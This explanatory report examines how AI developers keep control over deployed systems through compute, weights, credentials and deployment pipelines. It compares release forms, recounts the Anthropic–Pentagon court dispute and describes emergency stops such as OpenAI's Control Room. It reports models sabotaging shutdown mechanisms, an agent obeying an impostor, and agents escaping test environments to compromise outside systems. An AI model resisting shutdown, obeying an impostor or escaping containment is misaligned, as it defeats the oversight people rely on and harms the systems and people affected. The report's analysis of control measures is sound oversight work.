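# Keeping control of deployed AI systems through retained access to compute, weights, credentials and pipelines

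## The parts of a deployed AI system and what it means to control them

Retained control is an AI developer's power to observe, change, restrict or stop a system after other people have begun to use it. A developer has this power as long as it holds something the system needs in order to run or act. Four such control points matter most: the computers that run the model (compute), the file of learned numbers that makes up the model (its weights), the keys and accounts that give access to services (credentials), and the process that puts new versions into use (the deployment pipeline). A company that offers its model over a network usually keeps control of most of these. A company that publishes the weights for anyone to download permanently loses most of its control because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, nobody can recall such a model after release.

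### One request, from login to bank

Suppose a company's accounts clerk tells an AI agent to pay a supplier's approved invoice. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal on its own. This one is hosted, meaning that its weights stay on machines the developer controls and the clerk reaches the model over the network.

The request arrives with a credential, such as a login or a secret key, which proves that the clerk's company may use the service. If the developer has cancelled that credential, the request goes no further. Otherwise the serving code, which is ordinary software, checks the account's limits, may pass the request through filters, and adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer or the customer has written. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adds two more pieces here in the hosted service that *Scaling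 Managed Agents* describes. A program called the harness calls the model in a loop and routes its requests for tools, and a log called the session grows with every step and loses nothing.

Training sets the weights, which are numbers stored in a file. The file does nothing until the serving code loads it onto accelerators, which are chips built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic. The code then turns the user's request into numbers and combines them with the weights to produce the next piece of text, repeating this until the reply is complete. This process, called inference, doesn't change the weights, so the same file can serve many users at once on many machines.

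The model still outputs only text. In the clerk's case, the text is a line in a set format that calls the payment tool with a sum and an account number, and no money has moved yet. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, builds much of a legal theory on this gap between request and action. A model instructed to send an email only emits a request, and whether the email goes out depends on the program that holds the account.

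In Anthropic's design, the harness sends the request to a proxy program, along with a token tied to the session. The proxy fetches the real credential from a vault and calls the outside service. The harness never has the credential, and the sandbox, the isolated environment where model-written code runs, cannot reach it. An earlier design kept credentials and model-written code in the same container. Anthropic separated them because a stolen token would have let an attacker open new, unrestricted sessions.

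The bank receives an instruction with a valid credential and pays. The harness adds the bank's confirmation to the log, and the model generates a message telling the clerk that the supplier has been paid. This whole sequence depends on earlier decisions made in the deployment pipeline, where somebody approved this version of the weights, this system prompt, these filters and this harness, and put them into service.

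### Who holds each control point

| Control point | In the clerk's request | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Accelerators and servers | The developer, or a cloud company that rents machines to it; the customer, if the model runs on the customer's own machines |
| Weights | The file on the accelerators | The developer, in a hosted service; the customer too, if it has received a copy |
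| Credentials | The clerk's login; the key to the bank account | The developer issues the login; the bank issues the key, and the customer lends it to the agent |
| Pipeline | The versions of model, prompt, filters and code | The developer, for its own service; the customer, for the instructions and tools it has added |

Control of some parts is divided in ways the table doesn't show. A developer that rents its servers controls the compute only through a contract, and the cloud company could switch the machines off without the developer's involvement. The developer can cancel the clerk's login, but it cannot cancel the key at the bank and can only delete its stored copy or refuse to use it. The bank or the customer can cancel the key, which ends all payments without any change to the model.

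Customers can also keep control of the resources an agent works on. Anthropic lets them connect the agent to resources inside their own private cloud network, so that one company runs inference and another holds the files being edited. Either side can then break the connection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to separate agent execution, supporting infrastructure and inference where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The drawback of this separation is that no single party can see or stop the whole system.

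### Five powers

The word "control" loosely covers at least five powers: to see what a system is doing, to change it, to restrict who may use it and for what, to stop it, and to undo what it has done. Someone who has one of these powers often lacks the others, though people tend to assume they go together.

Control of a deployed system depends partly on being able to see what it is doing. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, one can reconstruct a whole run from its session log at any point. Under the company's older design, engineers had only a stream of events, in which a software bug, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked alike. To find out more, an engineer would have had to open the container, which often held user data, so in effect the company could not debug it. Anthropic owned the service and ran the container but could not properly look inside,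 and if the container failed, the session was lost.

A complete log may also fail to show that anything is wrong. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical firm that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's access and approves payments. Every action carries the trusted agent's identity, so the audit log looks legitimate and the firm is slow to notice the attack.

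An operator can have the power to stop a model without the power to restrict it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez reports that Anthropic had no means of sorting its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company restored access in stages up to 1 July, after training a classifier, a filter that sorts requests, to block a known way around the models' safeguards. With the classifier, Anthropic used its power to change the system by altering the software around the model.

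A developer may also be able to restrict a system that it cannot directly monitor. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) considers software that runs on the customer's own hardware and needs a licence key. The developer can end the customer's use by letting a time-limited licence lapse, but has no direct way to monitor that use in the meantime. Shevlane thought such locks less secure than their equivalents in a hosted service, because the user has a copy of the software and can try to alter it.

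A developer can also use these powers for reasons other than safety. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would wind down the contract under which the coding tool Cursor offers OpenAI's models, with a proposed shutoff on 12 November. No model had misbehaved, and OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It chose the longest notice period the contract provides so that developers could keep working. Customers who depend on a hosted model therefore risk losing access over a business dispute as well as in an emergency.

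Undoing is the weakest of the five. If the clerk notices a wrong account number and the developer halts the agent a second after the bank received its instruction, the instruction stands. An opinion article in Gulf News discusses the same case and says the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or still open to cancellation. It adds that if the agent was altering customer records, a halt prevents further changes but does not correct the ones already made. Developers can return a service to an earlier version, a procedure called rollback, but this restores only the software, and recovering the payment to the supplier is a matter for the bank.

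### Why the model need not cooperate

Perez argues that the program that carries out a hosted model's requests is conventional software and that, whatever text the model produces, people can stop the program by revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection. Much of the public discussion of "kill switches" is about whether an advanced model would let people switch it off, which is mostly irrelevant to controlling a hosted system.

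Experiments give good reason to prefer that route. Perez cites work by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for certain models. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown did not reliably help, and moving them into the system prompt made most models more likely to resist. Those situations were contrived, but models also resisted shutdown at a rate of roughly 16% in a benchmark of benign, realistic scenarios. Nobody knows the rate in ordinary use, but 16% is far too high for a safeguard that has to work when someone needs it. An agent may also obey the wrong person. One deployed agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges when told to by a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

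So the control has to sit outside the model. It depends first on exclusive possession, because withholding something works only if the system cannot get it elsewhere. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal treatment of AI agents, points out that revoking a credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents further down the chain, and so "does not wholly depend" on the agent's cooperation. The qualification is right, because an agent that has obtained a key from another issuer still has that key. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got past the limits of a test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since called the episode a "warning shot" and concluded that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now work around technical controls. Even a control that does not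 need the model's consent therefore depends on barriers the model cannot get past.

Control also depends on someone knowing that something is wrong. OpenAI was running the agents in that incident and could have halted them, but it traced the intrusion to them only days after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI has responded by using more compute to automatically monitor its models' written reasoning, with an overhead of roughly 20% of the monitored workloads, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

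Control also requires someone who is willing to act. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and lay caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him. None of them pressed the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Halting a profitable service on an uncertain alarm is harder than pressing that button. OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is meant to remove hesitation. Responders have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they cannot, the activity should stop. Under such a rule, indecision leads to a halt instead of letting the system keep running. Only practice can show whether staff will follow the rule when a halt is expensive.

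### Copies, and the origin of the idea

CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. The phrase suits a machine with one location and one power cord, such as a factory press. Cutting the power stops the press, and if someone stole it, its absence would be obvious.

A model's weights are stored as a file, and an exact copy of that file can do whatever the original can. Copying requires little beyond storage and data transfer, and it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A developer makes copies itself to spread one model over many accelerators, and it can stop them all because each one runs behind its own serving code. A copy on an outsider's machine runs without that code, and cutting the power in the developer's data centre would stop only the developer's copies.

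The need for compute limits who can run a copied model file, but it gives the developer no control over those who can. Solaiman (2023) noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that personal hardware was unlikely to support large models.

The idea of organising the release of AI around this fact goes back to Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford. Developers at the time were debating which research outputs to publish. Shevlane argued that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that withholding some of the information is a poor way to govern the tool. Microsoft researchers had tried it with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and could use the full model. Developers also cannot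 take back information once they have shared it, and recipients can pass it on.

Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use the tool while the developer keeps the underlying information. The developer sets rules on use, watches for violations, bars users who break the rules and withdraws capabilities that turn out to be harmful. It must also prevent users from modifying or reproducing the model, since they could otherwise remove the rules. His main early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a web page or a programming interface. Shevlane raised the objection that this concentrates power in the developer's hands. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that handing out copies gives each recipient freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it.

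A year later, Solaiman, at Hugging Face, described the choices as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. A developer that offers a hosted model to selected users can revoke their access. Solaiman warned that limiting a download to selected users is much less reliable, because they can send the weights to someone else. In 2022, Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked twelve days after the hosted release.

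## Choosing a form of release

How a developer releases a model largely determines how much control it keeps afterwards. The seven forms of release compared here are listed roughly from most control to least.

In internal use, only the developer's staff run the model. Under developer hosting, customers use it over a network. Under third-party hosting, a cloud company serves the model from its data centres. A static deployment is a fixed copy inside one customer's environment, which the developer cannot access or update without help. An on-device model runs on the user's phone, laptop or vehicle. Some developers send weights only to recipients they have vetted, and others publish open weights for anyone to download.

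| Form | See | Change | Restrict | Stop | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, if the effects stay in-house |
| Developer hosting | Yes, within privacy terms | Yes | Yes, account by account | Yes | Software only |
| Third-party hosting | What the cloud company passes on | With the cloud company's help | Mostly through the cloud company | With the cloud company's help | Software only, with the same help |
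| Static deployment | No | Only by a replacement the customer accepts | By contract | No | No |
| On-device | What the device reports | If the device connects and accepts updates | By licence key | When the licence lapses | No |
| Vetted recipients | No | Only by offering a new version | By choice of recipient, then by contract | No | No |
| Open weights | No | Only by offering a new version | By licence terms | No | No |

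The last column is nearly empty because rollback restores only the software. Internal use does better only when the model works on the company's own files, which staff can restore from backups. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running its agents internally, but undoing the effects was up to another company.

An on-device model seems to leave the developer more than a static deployment does, and with an honest user it may. It ranks lower because every user holds the file and can tamper with the licence lock, as Shevlane warned, and the developer has no single responsible customer to call. (Hardware that makes a remote copy harder to free from its keys is a matter of guarding the weights.)

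When a developer releases weights only to vetted recipients, its strongest control is choosing who gets them. After that, it relies on the recipients' honesty and the contract. Licence terms on open weights are weaker still. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work, which the licence prohibited.

The table leaves out the developer's influence through training, which persists under every form of release and mattered a great deal in court. A model trained to refuse certain requests keeps refusing them wherever it runs, at least until someone with access to the weights retrains it.

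### What a third-party cloud changes

A cloud company that serves someone else's model has a working copy of the weights on its own machines. If it also holds the customer's account, as it often does, it can cut the customer off without asking the developer, while the developer has to go through the cloud company to do the same. How much access the developer keeps depends on the contract, and a commercial service may leave the developer far more than a classified one.

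The US military's use of Claude is unusually well documented because two lawsuits made the details public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Claude Gov models are for national security customers, and the Pentagon gets them through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor and has no further part in the deployment.

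Updates need the consent of other organisations. Claude models can't be patched like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model before they approve it, giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. The approval requirement protects the customer from unwelcome changes, but it also delays repairs that the developer considers urgent.

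The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, monitoring and a usage policy. The effects of training carried over to military systems with the weights. Commercial monitoring can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, but the military version only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy remains only as a contract term, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically or check directly.

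Other parties could stop Claude quickly without Anthropic's help. After President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, the General Services Administration announced that it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models on its USAi platform, and the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks.

Shared control also makes ordinary faults slower to trace. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the general commercial model instead of a government version, and Anthropic, outside partners and the government had to work together to resolve the problem. The Pentagon's lawyers later raised the episode repeatedly, though the court found no sign that anyone at the agency had suspected malice.

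### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The dispute began over contract terms in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. Trump issued his order to the agencies about an hour before the deadline, and the formal designation followed on 3 March.

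The case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during operations. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a March filing in which government lawyers repeated the claim, saying Anthropic might act before or during an operation if it thought the military was crossing its "red lines". On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leadership would alter Claude or shut it off.

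Anthropic answered on 20 March with a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. According to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, he wrote that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch", and that its staff can neither log into a Pentagon system to modify or disable a model nor read military users' prompts. Any update would need consent from both the government and Amazon Web Services, which runs the cloud the government uses for Claude. In its appeal brief of 22 April, the company took the same position and added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

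Ramasamy works for Anthropic and had a strong interest in saying this. But the government produced nothing to rebut him, and its own lawyers relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing. In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the shut-off claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government was telling the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It now worried that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

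This second charge is harder to answer. Evidence about log-ins and network connections can settle whether a supplier is able to switch off a static copy, but not what the supplier trained into the copy before handing it over. For that, the customer has to trust the supplier or run its own tests, and a test can miss behaviour that appears only in conditions nobody thought to try.

Judge Rita Lin heard the California case on 30 July, and Parloff (2026) followed the hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She noted that the record did not explain why the Pentagon's own testing would fail to catch hidden biases. She also observed that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, so the danger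 was not particular to Anthropic. The statute concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts, not open insistence on a contract term.

A second suit, in Washington, concerned a different statute with broader wording. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. The court told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery, and noted that the Pentagon relied on the company for regular updates. At the argument on 19 May, the absence of a remote switch did not reassure two judges. Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

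On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that a supplier's motive is irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", placed among words like "sabotage", should mean hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that the government could now use the supply chain risk label against any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions it dislikes. On 13 October Anthropic asked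 the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two rulings can be reconciled. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to a deployed model, and the Washington majority did not need such access for its conclusion because training was enough. A developer therefore cannot shut off a static deployment, but it keeps most of its influence over how the model behaves. It can also decline to supply the next version, which would not stop the copy already running but would soon affect a customer that depends on regular updates.

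A supplier with no technical means of control can still get some through a contract. Michael complained that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role" in operations. He later explained that, at a December 2025 meeting, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a general could reasonably dislike having to make that call, and a supplier that waives that requirement can rely only on the model's training to enforce its red lines.

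The Washington ruling may make retained control a liability for a developer that wants government customers. The National Law Review argues that a software provider could now count as a risk if it can cut off access for non-payment, because it could "deny" the government its service, or if it can push updates, because it might "manipulate" the product. If agencies adopt this reading of the statute, which is not part of the ruling, the powers in the table's upper rows will count against a supplier.

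### The case for giving up control, and for keeping it

The Pentagon has data it will not show to a supplier and work it cannot allow a supplier to interrupt. Many civilian organisations have less extreme forms of the same two problems, and some need a model where there is no reliable internet connection. A local copy solves these problems. It would also have protected customers from the sudden withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and it would protect Cursor's users from OpenAI's planned shutoff in November.

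*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the wider argument for open weights. It was written for Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation working on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models. Some research on how models work requires the weights themselves, which a hosted interface doesn't expose. With the weights, outsiders can check a developer's safety claims, and security testers can attack a model with the same tools that criminals would use. Defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines during an attack, without relying on a handful of suppliers. People can tune it for languages that no large company finds profitable. Openness also spreads power by lowering the cost of entry for competitors, giving poorer countries models to study and adapt, and allowing more people a say in how societies govern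 AI.

Nobody has measured the economic value of open weights well. Özcan and colleagues quote estimates that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the European Union and that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run. They infer that open weights may bring similar gains, which is plausible, but neither estimate is about AI models.

However, nobody can recall published weights, whereas a developer can always publish a closed model later. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that once someone downloads a copy, the developer can no longer monitor or limit its use, investigate abuse, update its safeguards or withdraw it. They also note that safety tests apply to the version the developer tested. Researchers have undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. A model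 that passed its safety tests could therefore be circulating within days in a form that would have failed them.

Open release can reduce resilience, although resilience is usually an argument for openness. Tse and colleagues note that many applications are built on a few open models, so a flaw in one model can cause failures in many places at once. The provider of a hosted model can fix such a flaw for every user, but a fix to open weights helps only those who install it. A hosted provider can also mark its output as machine-made, while a user who runs the model locally can remove the marks.

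Sources disagree about how dangerous a model must be before these costs outweigh the benefits. The US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not prove safety, since capabilities are advancing quickly and the first clear evidence that a model is dangerous might arrive after its release. Tse and colleagues offer some support for openness, noting that the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run or retrain, so the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. They also leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

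Different benefits need different forms of release. Privacy, offline use and protection against a sudden cut-off need a local copy, which a static deployment provides to one customer without making the weights public. A good deal of safety research needs the weights, but vetted researchers could do much of it under an agreement with the developer. Only open weights allow scrutiny by people the developer would never have chosen and spread power to those who can't get a contract. For a model of modest ability, these benefits are worth having and carry almost no risk. If a model could help a stranger carry out a serious attack, a developer that publishes the weights is relying on its tests having been right, and it can't recall the weights if they were wrong.

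### Tiered and staged release

Several proposals try to turn this trade-off into rules. Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States, published the most detailed one in September 2026. They propose three tiers, with access narrowing as a system's capability and potential for harm grow.

| Tier | Purpose | What access would require | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Learning | Education and AI literacy | Nothing; anonymous use is acceptable | Open |
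| 2, Exploration | Research and development below the frontier | Registration, identity checks and recorded use, stricter as capability rises | Open or gated |
| 3, Frontier | The most capable and consequential systems | A vetted organisation and purpose, full logging, and the provider's power to slow, revoke, patch or retire | Not publicly downloadable |

A system's tier depends on four measures: capability, autonomy, field of use, and the declared purpose together with the safety evidence. Each measure is assigned a tier, and the system goes in the highest of them, so a developer cannot get a powerful system into Tier 1 by calling it educational. Tests of how much a system's capabilities would help someone carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks should be the main basis for separating Tier 2 from Tier 3. Toh and Jain treat training compute only as a rough minimum, because efficiency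 keeps improving.

The autonomy scale runs from 0 to 4. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming, and at level 2 it carries out longer plans with human checkpoints. A level 3 system works for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions, and a level 4 system can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3, the top tier, even if the underlying model is unremarkable. An agent that paid a company's invoices for weeks without supervision would probably qualify for Tier 3, so the tier might include a lot of ordinary business software.

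A developer would also have to show that its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. Until the developer supplies the evidence, its system could go provisionally into the next tier up. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify the tier assignments. An international body modeled on the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, would publish common criteria.

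Tier 2, the middle tier, includes "gated downloads" as an option and lists monitoring and revocation among the powers that survive where access is gated. But gating a download only identifies the person who took the file. Toh and Jain themselves write that every such power over a copy disappears once somebody has downloaded it, and Solaiman had warned about limited downloads years earlier. Hosting is therefore the only Tier 2 option for a model whose access may need to be revoked.

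Tier 3 lists defence among its main applications and requires a provider that can slow, revoke and retire the system. The Pentagon said it found that power intolerable in a supplier, and it has the money to buy from someone else. Toh and Jain say that regulators should administer the tiers, which might help if the regulator also held the power to revoke, though few defence ministries would welcome that either.

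Tse and colleagues would leave the decision to the developer but make it more cautious. A company that hosts its model can accept a higher level of tested risk, because its safeguards and account controls may reduce the harm. A company that publishes weights can't rely on these protections, so it should set a lower threshold for the test results that trigger concern. Under the framework, the company decides how much lower by considering where people will use the model, who might abuse it, what abilities it adds and how well society could cope, without combining these into a single score. The year before, Özcan and colleagues had proposed the simpler test of publishing only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated.

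Staged release applies the same caution over time. Anthropic released its Mythos model this way in April 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, announced a programme limited to defensive cybersecurity work, and later extended access to government partners. Each stage yields evidence about real use while the developer can still reverse the release. The developer has to keep the weights secure throughout, because a leak ends the staging early, as happened with Stable Diffusion.

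### Which powers must survive

These arguments suggest an order in which to make the decision.

1. List the worst harms that tests have demonstrated or cannot rule out. Test the model as others could make it, with tools attached, and retrained if they will have the weights.
2. For each harm, name the power that would limit it after release. Misuse spread over thousands of requests calls for sight and restriction, because someone has to notice the pattern and bar the user. An agent that strays from its task calls for a quick stop, and a hidden flaw calls for the power to change every running copy. Where nobody could reverse the harm, stopping comes too late, and the developer must be able to restrict access beforehand.
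3. Ask how good the tests are. If they are few, or cover only the unmodified model, require the powers that a more dangerous model would need.
4. Start at the bottom of the table of release forms and move up to the first form that keeps every power on the list.
5. Find out who shares each power. If stopping the model depends on a cloud company, get the duty into the contract and rehearse it.
6. Release in that form or a more closed one, and write down what evidence would justify opening further.

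The developer of a small model for teaching arithmetic needs none of the five powers if the model stays harmless after determined attempts to retrain it, and can publish the weights. For a coding agent that finds serious security flaws, the developer needs all but the last power, so the agent should run on the developer's own servers or with a cloud company that has agreed to act within minutes. A moderately capable model with limited testing should be hosted the same way until the tests improve.

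A classified customer is the hard case, because the procedure may require a power that the customer refuses to leave with the supplier. The two can then divide that power. The Pentagon can stop its own copy of Claude faster than Anthropic could, but it presumably would not do so when the harm the developer fears comes from a use the Pentagon wants. In that situation the developer has to rely on training and a contract, and if it judges those too weak for the harm in question, it can refuse to supply the model. Anthropic said in February that if the Pentagon chose to remove Claude, it would help move the work to another provider without disrupting military operations.

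## Cutting off the computation

A developer that hosts its own model can stop it by withholding the computing power it runs on. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a switch that stops a research job this way within 35 seconds. This is the switch's stop latency, the time from the decision to stop a system until the system can do nothing more. Reaching the decision takes much longer, up to an hour under targets OpenAI published three months earlier.

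### Five places for a stop

The accounts clerk's payment agent runs in a loop inside the harness, and whoever runs the harness could kill that process. The developer could make its inference service refuse the agent's requests. Either of them could block the network link, and the data centre's operator could switch off the machines or cut power to the building.

| Place | What a stop there does | What it misses |
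|---|---|---|
| Agent process | Ends the loop that calls the model | Other agents and programs that this one has started |
| Inference service | Refuses the agent any more model output | Scripts already running; a model from another supplier |
| Network | Separates the agent from its tools, its data and any model outside its own environment | A model running beside the agent; instructions already sent |
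| Machine | Halts everything on the chosen servers | The same service on other servers |
| Power | Halts a whole data centre | Other data centres |

Stops near the top of the table are more precise than those near the bottom. For example, an accelerator may be generating text for many customers at once, so switching it off to halt one agent interrupts all the others. But stops near the bottom depend less on software that an agent might have altered.

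Most operators would first try killing the process, which is enough if the agent is merely stuck. This works badly once the agent has started other agents, because each runs its own loop and the operator has to find them all. If they all use one inference service under one account, the service can refuse every request from that account, and nobody has to find the individual agents.

A large service can keep running after losing a data center because cloud software routes traffic away from failed sites. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, notes that an emergency shutdown could end a training run or suspend an inference service concentrated in one place, while a distributed application might carry on elsewhere. To stop a distributed service by shutting down sites, the operator has to halt all of them or disable the rerouting first.

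### Cutting the link between agent and model

The NCSC has warned that stopping the AI process may not be enough to halt an agent (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). Organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communications between agents and the infrastructure running their model. The agency published this interim advice on 20 August 2026 in the blog post *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. Formal guidance will eventually replace it.

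Without a model, the agent is an ordinary program that can finish what it has been given but can't work out a next step. If the agent runs on the customer's machines and the model runs on the developer's, the customer can also cut the connection with a firewall rule, without the developer's help.

How well a cutoff works depends on what else the agent can reach. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the four-level scale of network restriction in the NCSC's advice. At level 1 the agent has unrestricted internet access, and at level 2 it can reach only an approved list of destinations. At level 3 it can reach only the service that runs its model. At level 4 it has no outside access at all, and the model runs inside the agent's sandbox.

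The link is easiest to cut at level 3, where blocking one connection leaves the agent without a model or network access. At level 1, an agent that loses its usual model might call another supplier's if it has an account there, so the operator has to block all its connections. Level 4 contains an agent best, but it has no link to cut, so the operator must stop the process or the machine. The developer can't help, because there is no hosted model to which it could refuse requests.

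The NCSC has a similar scale for computing, from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. Dedicated hardware costs more, but it makes the machine-level stop usable because the operator can switch the server off without disrupting anyone else's work.

The agency also suggests that organisations run early experiments during office hours, and allow overnight and weekend work only once the controls have proved effective. At night, staff may take longer to respond to an alarm than any switch takes to work.

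The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made such a stop on 28 July 2026. Its security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system, and the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that in one run the agent had acted on a real public software project. AISI then declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access. Stopping the related evaluations was sensible because the team couldn't yet know whether the same fault affected them. The alarm came from network traffic, which the institute could monitor without relying on the agent's reports of what it was doing. However, the review began only after the agent had acted outside the test.

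### How Control Room stops a job

OpenAI's emergency stop that July was much broader. After its agents compromised Hugging Face's systems, the company paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A significant number of those involving Astra, its most capable model, were still paused on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Tighter security requirements caused much of that delay, but the episode also shows why it is useful to be able to stop one job and leave the others running.

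OpenAI announced such a switch, Control Room, on 9 November. It connects the company's research inference workloads, including training runs, evaluations and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out roughly the following sequence.

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and asks for an identifier, citing an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
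2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier. The code attaches it to every request for model output.
3. The request goes to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on accelerators. Before generating anything, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
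5. The job's code keeps running and may send another request. The engine checks again, Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses to produce any output.

The stop therefore doesn't depend on the job's code, which might be faulty or influenced by the agent it is running. A job may use several models at once. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the refusal applies to all the models and engines associated with the identifier, so the job can't continue with a second model after losing the first.

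*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains why OpenAI put the check in the inference layer rather than in the research code. Many teams write research workloads and change them often, so someone would have to add the check to each new experiment and make sure that later edits didn't break it. The inference layer has fewer code paths, and they are centralised and uniform, so OpenAI can maintain the check in a few places and apply it to every research request.

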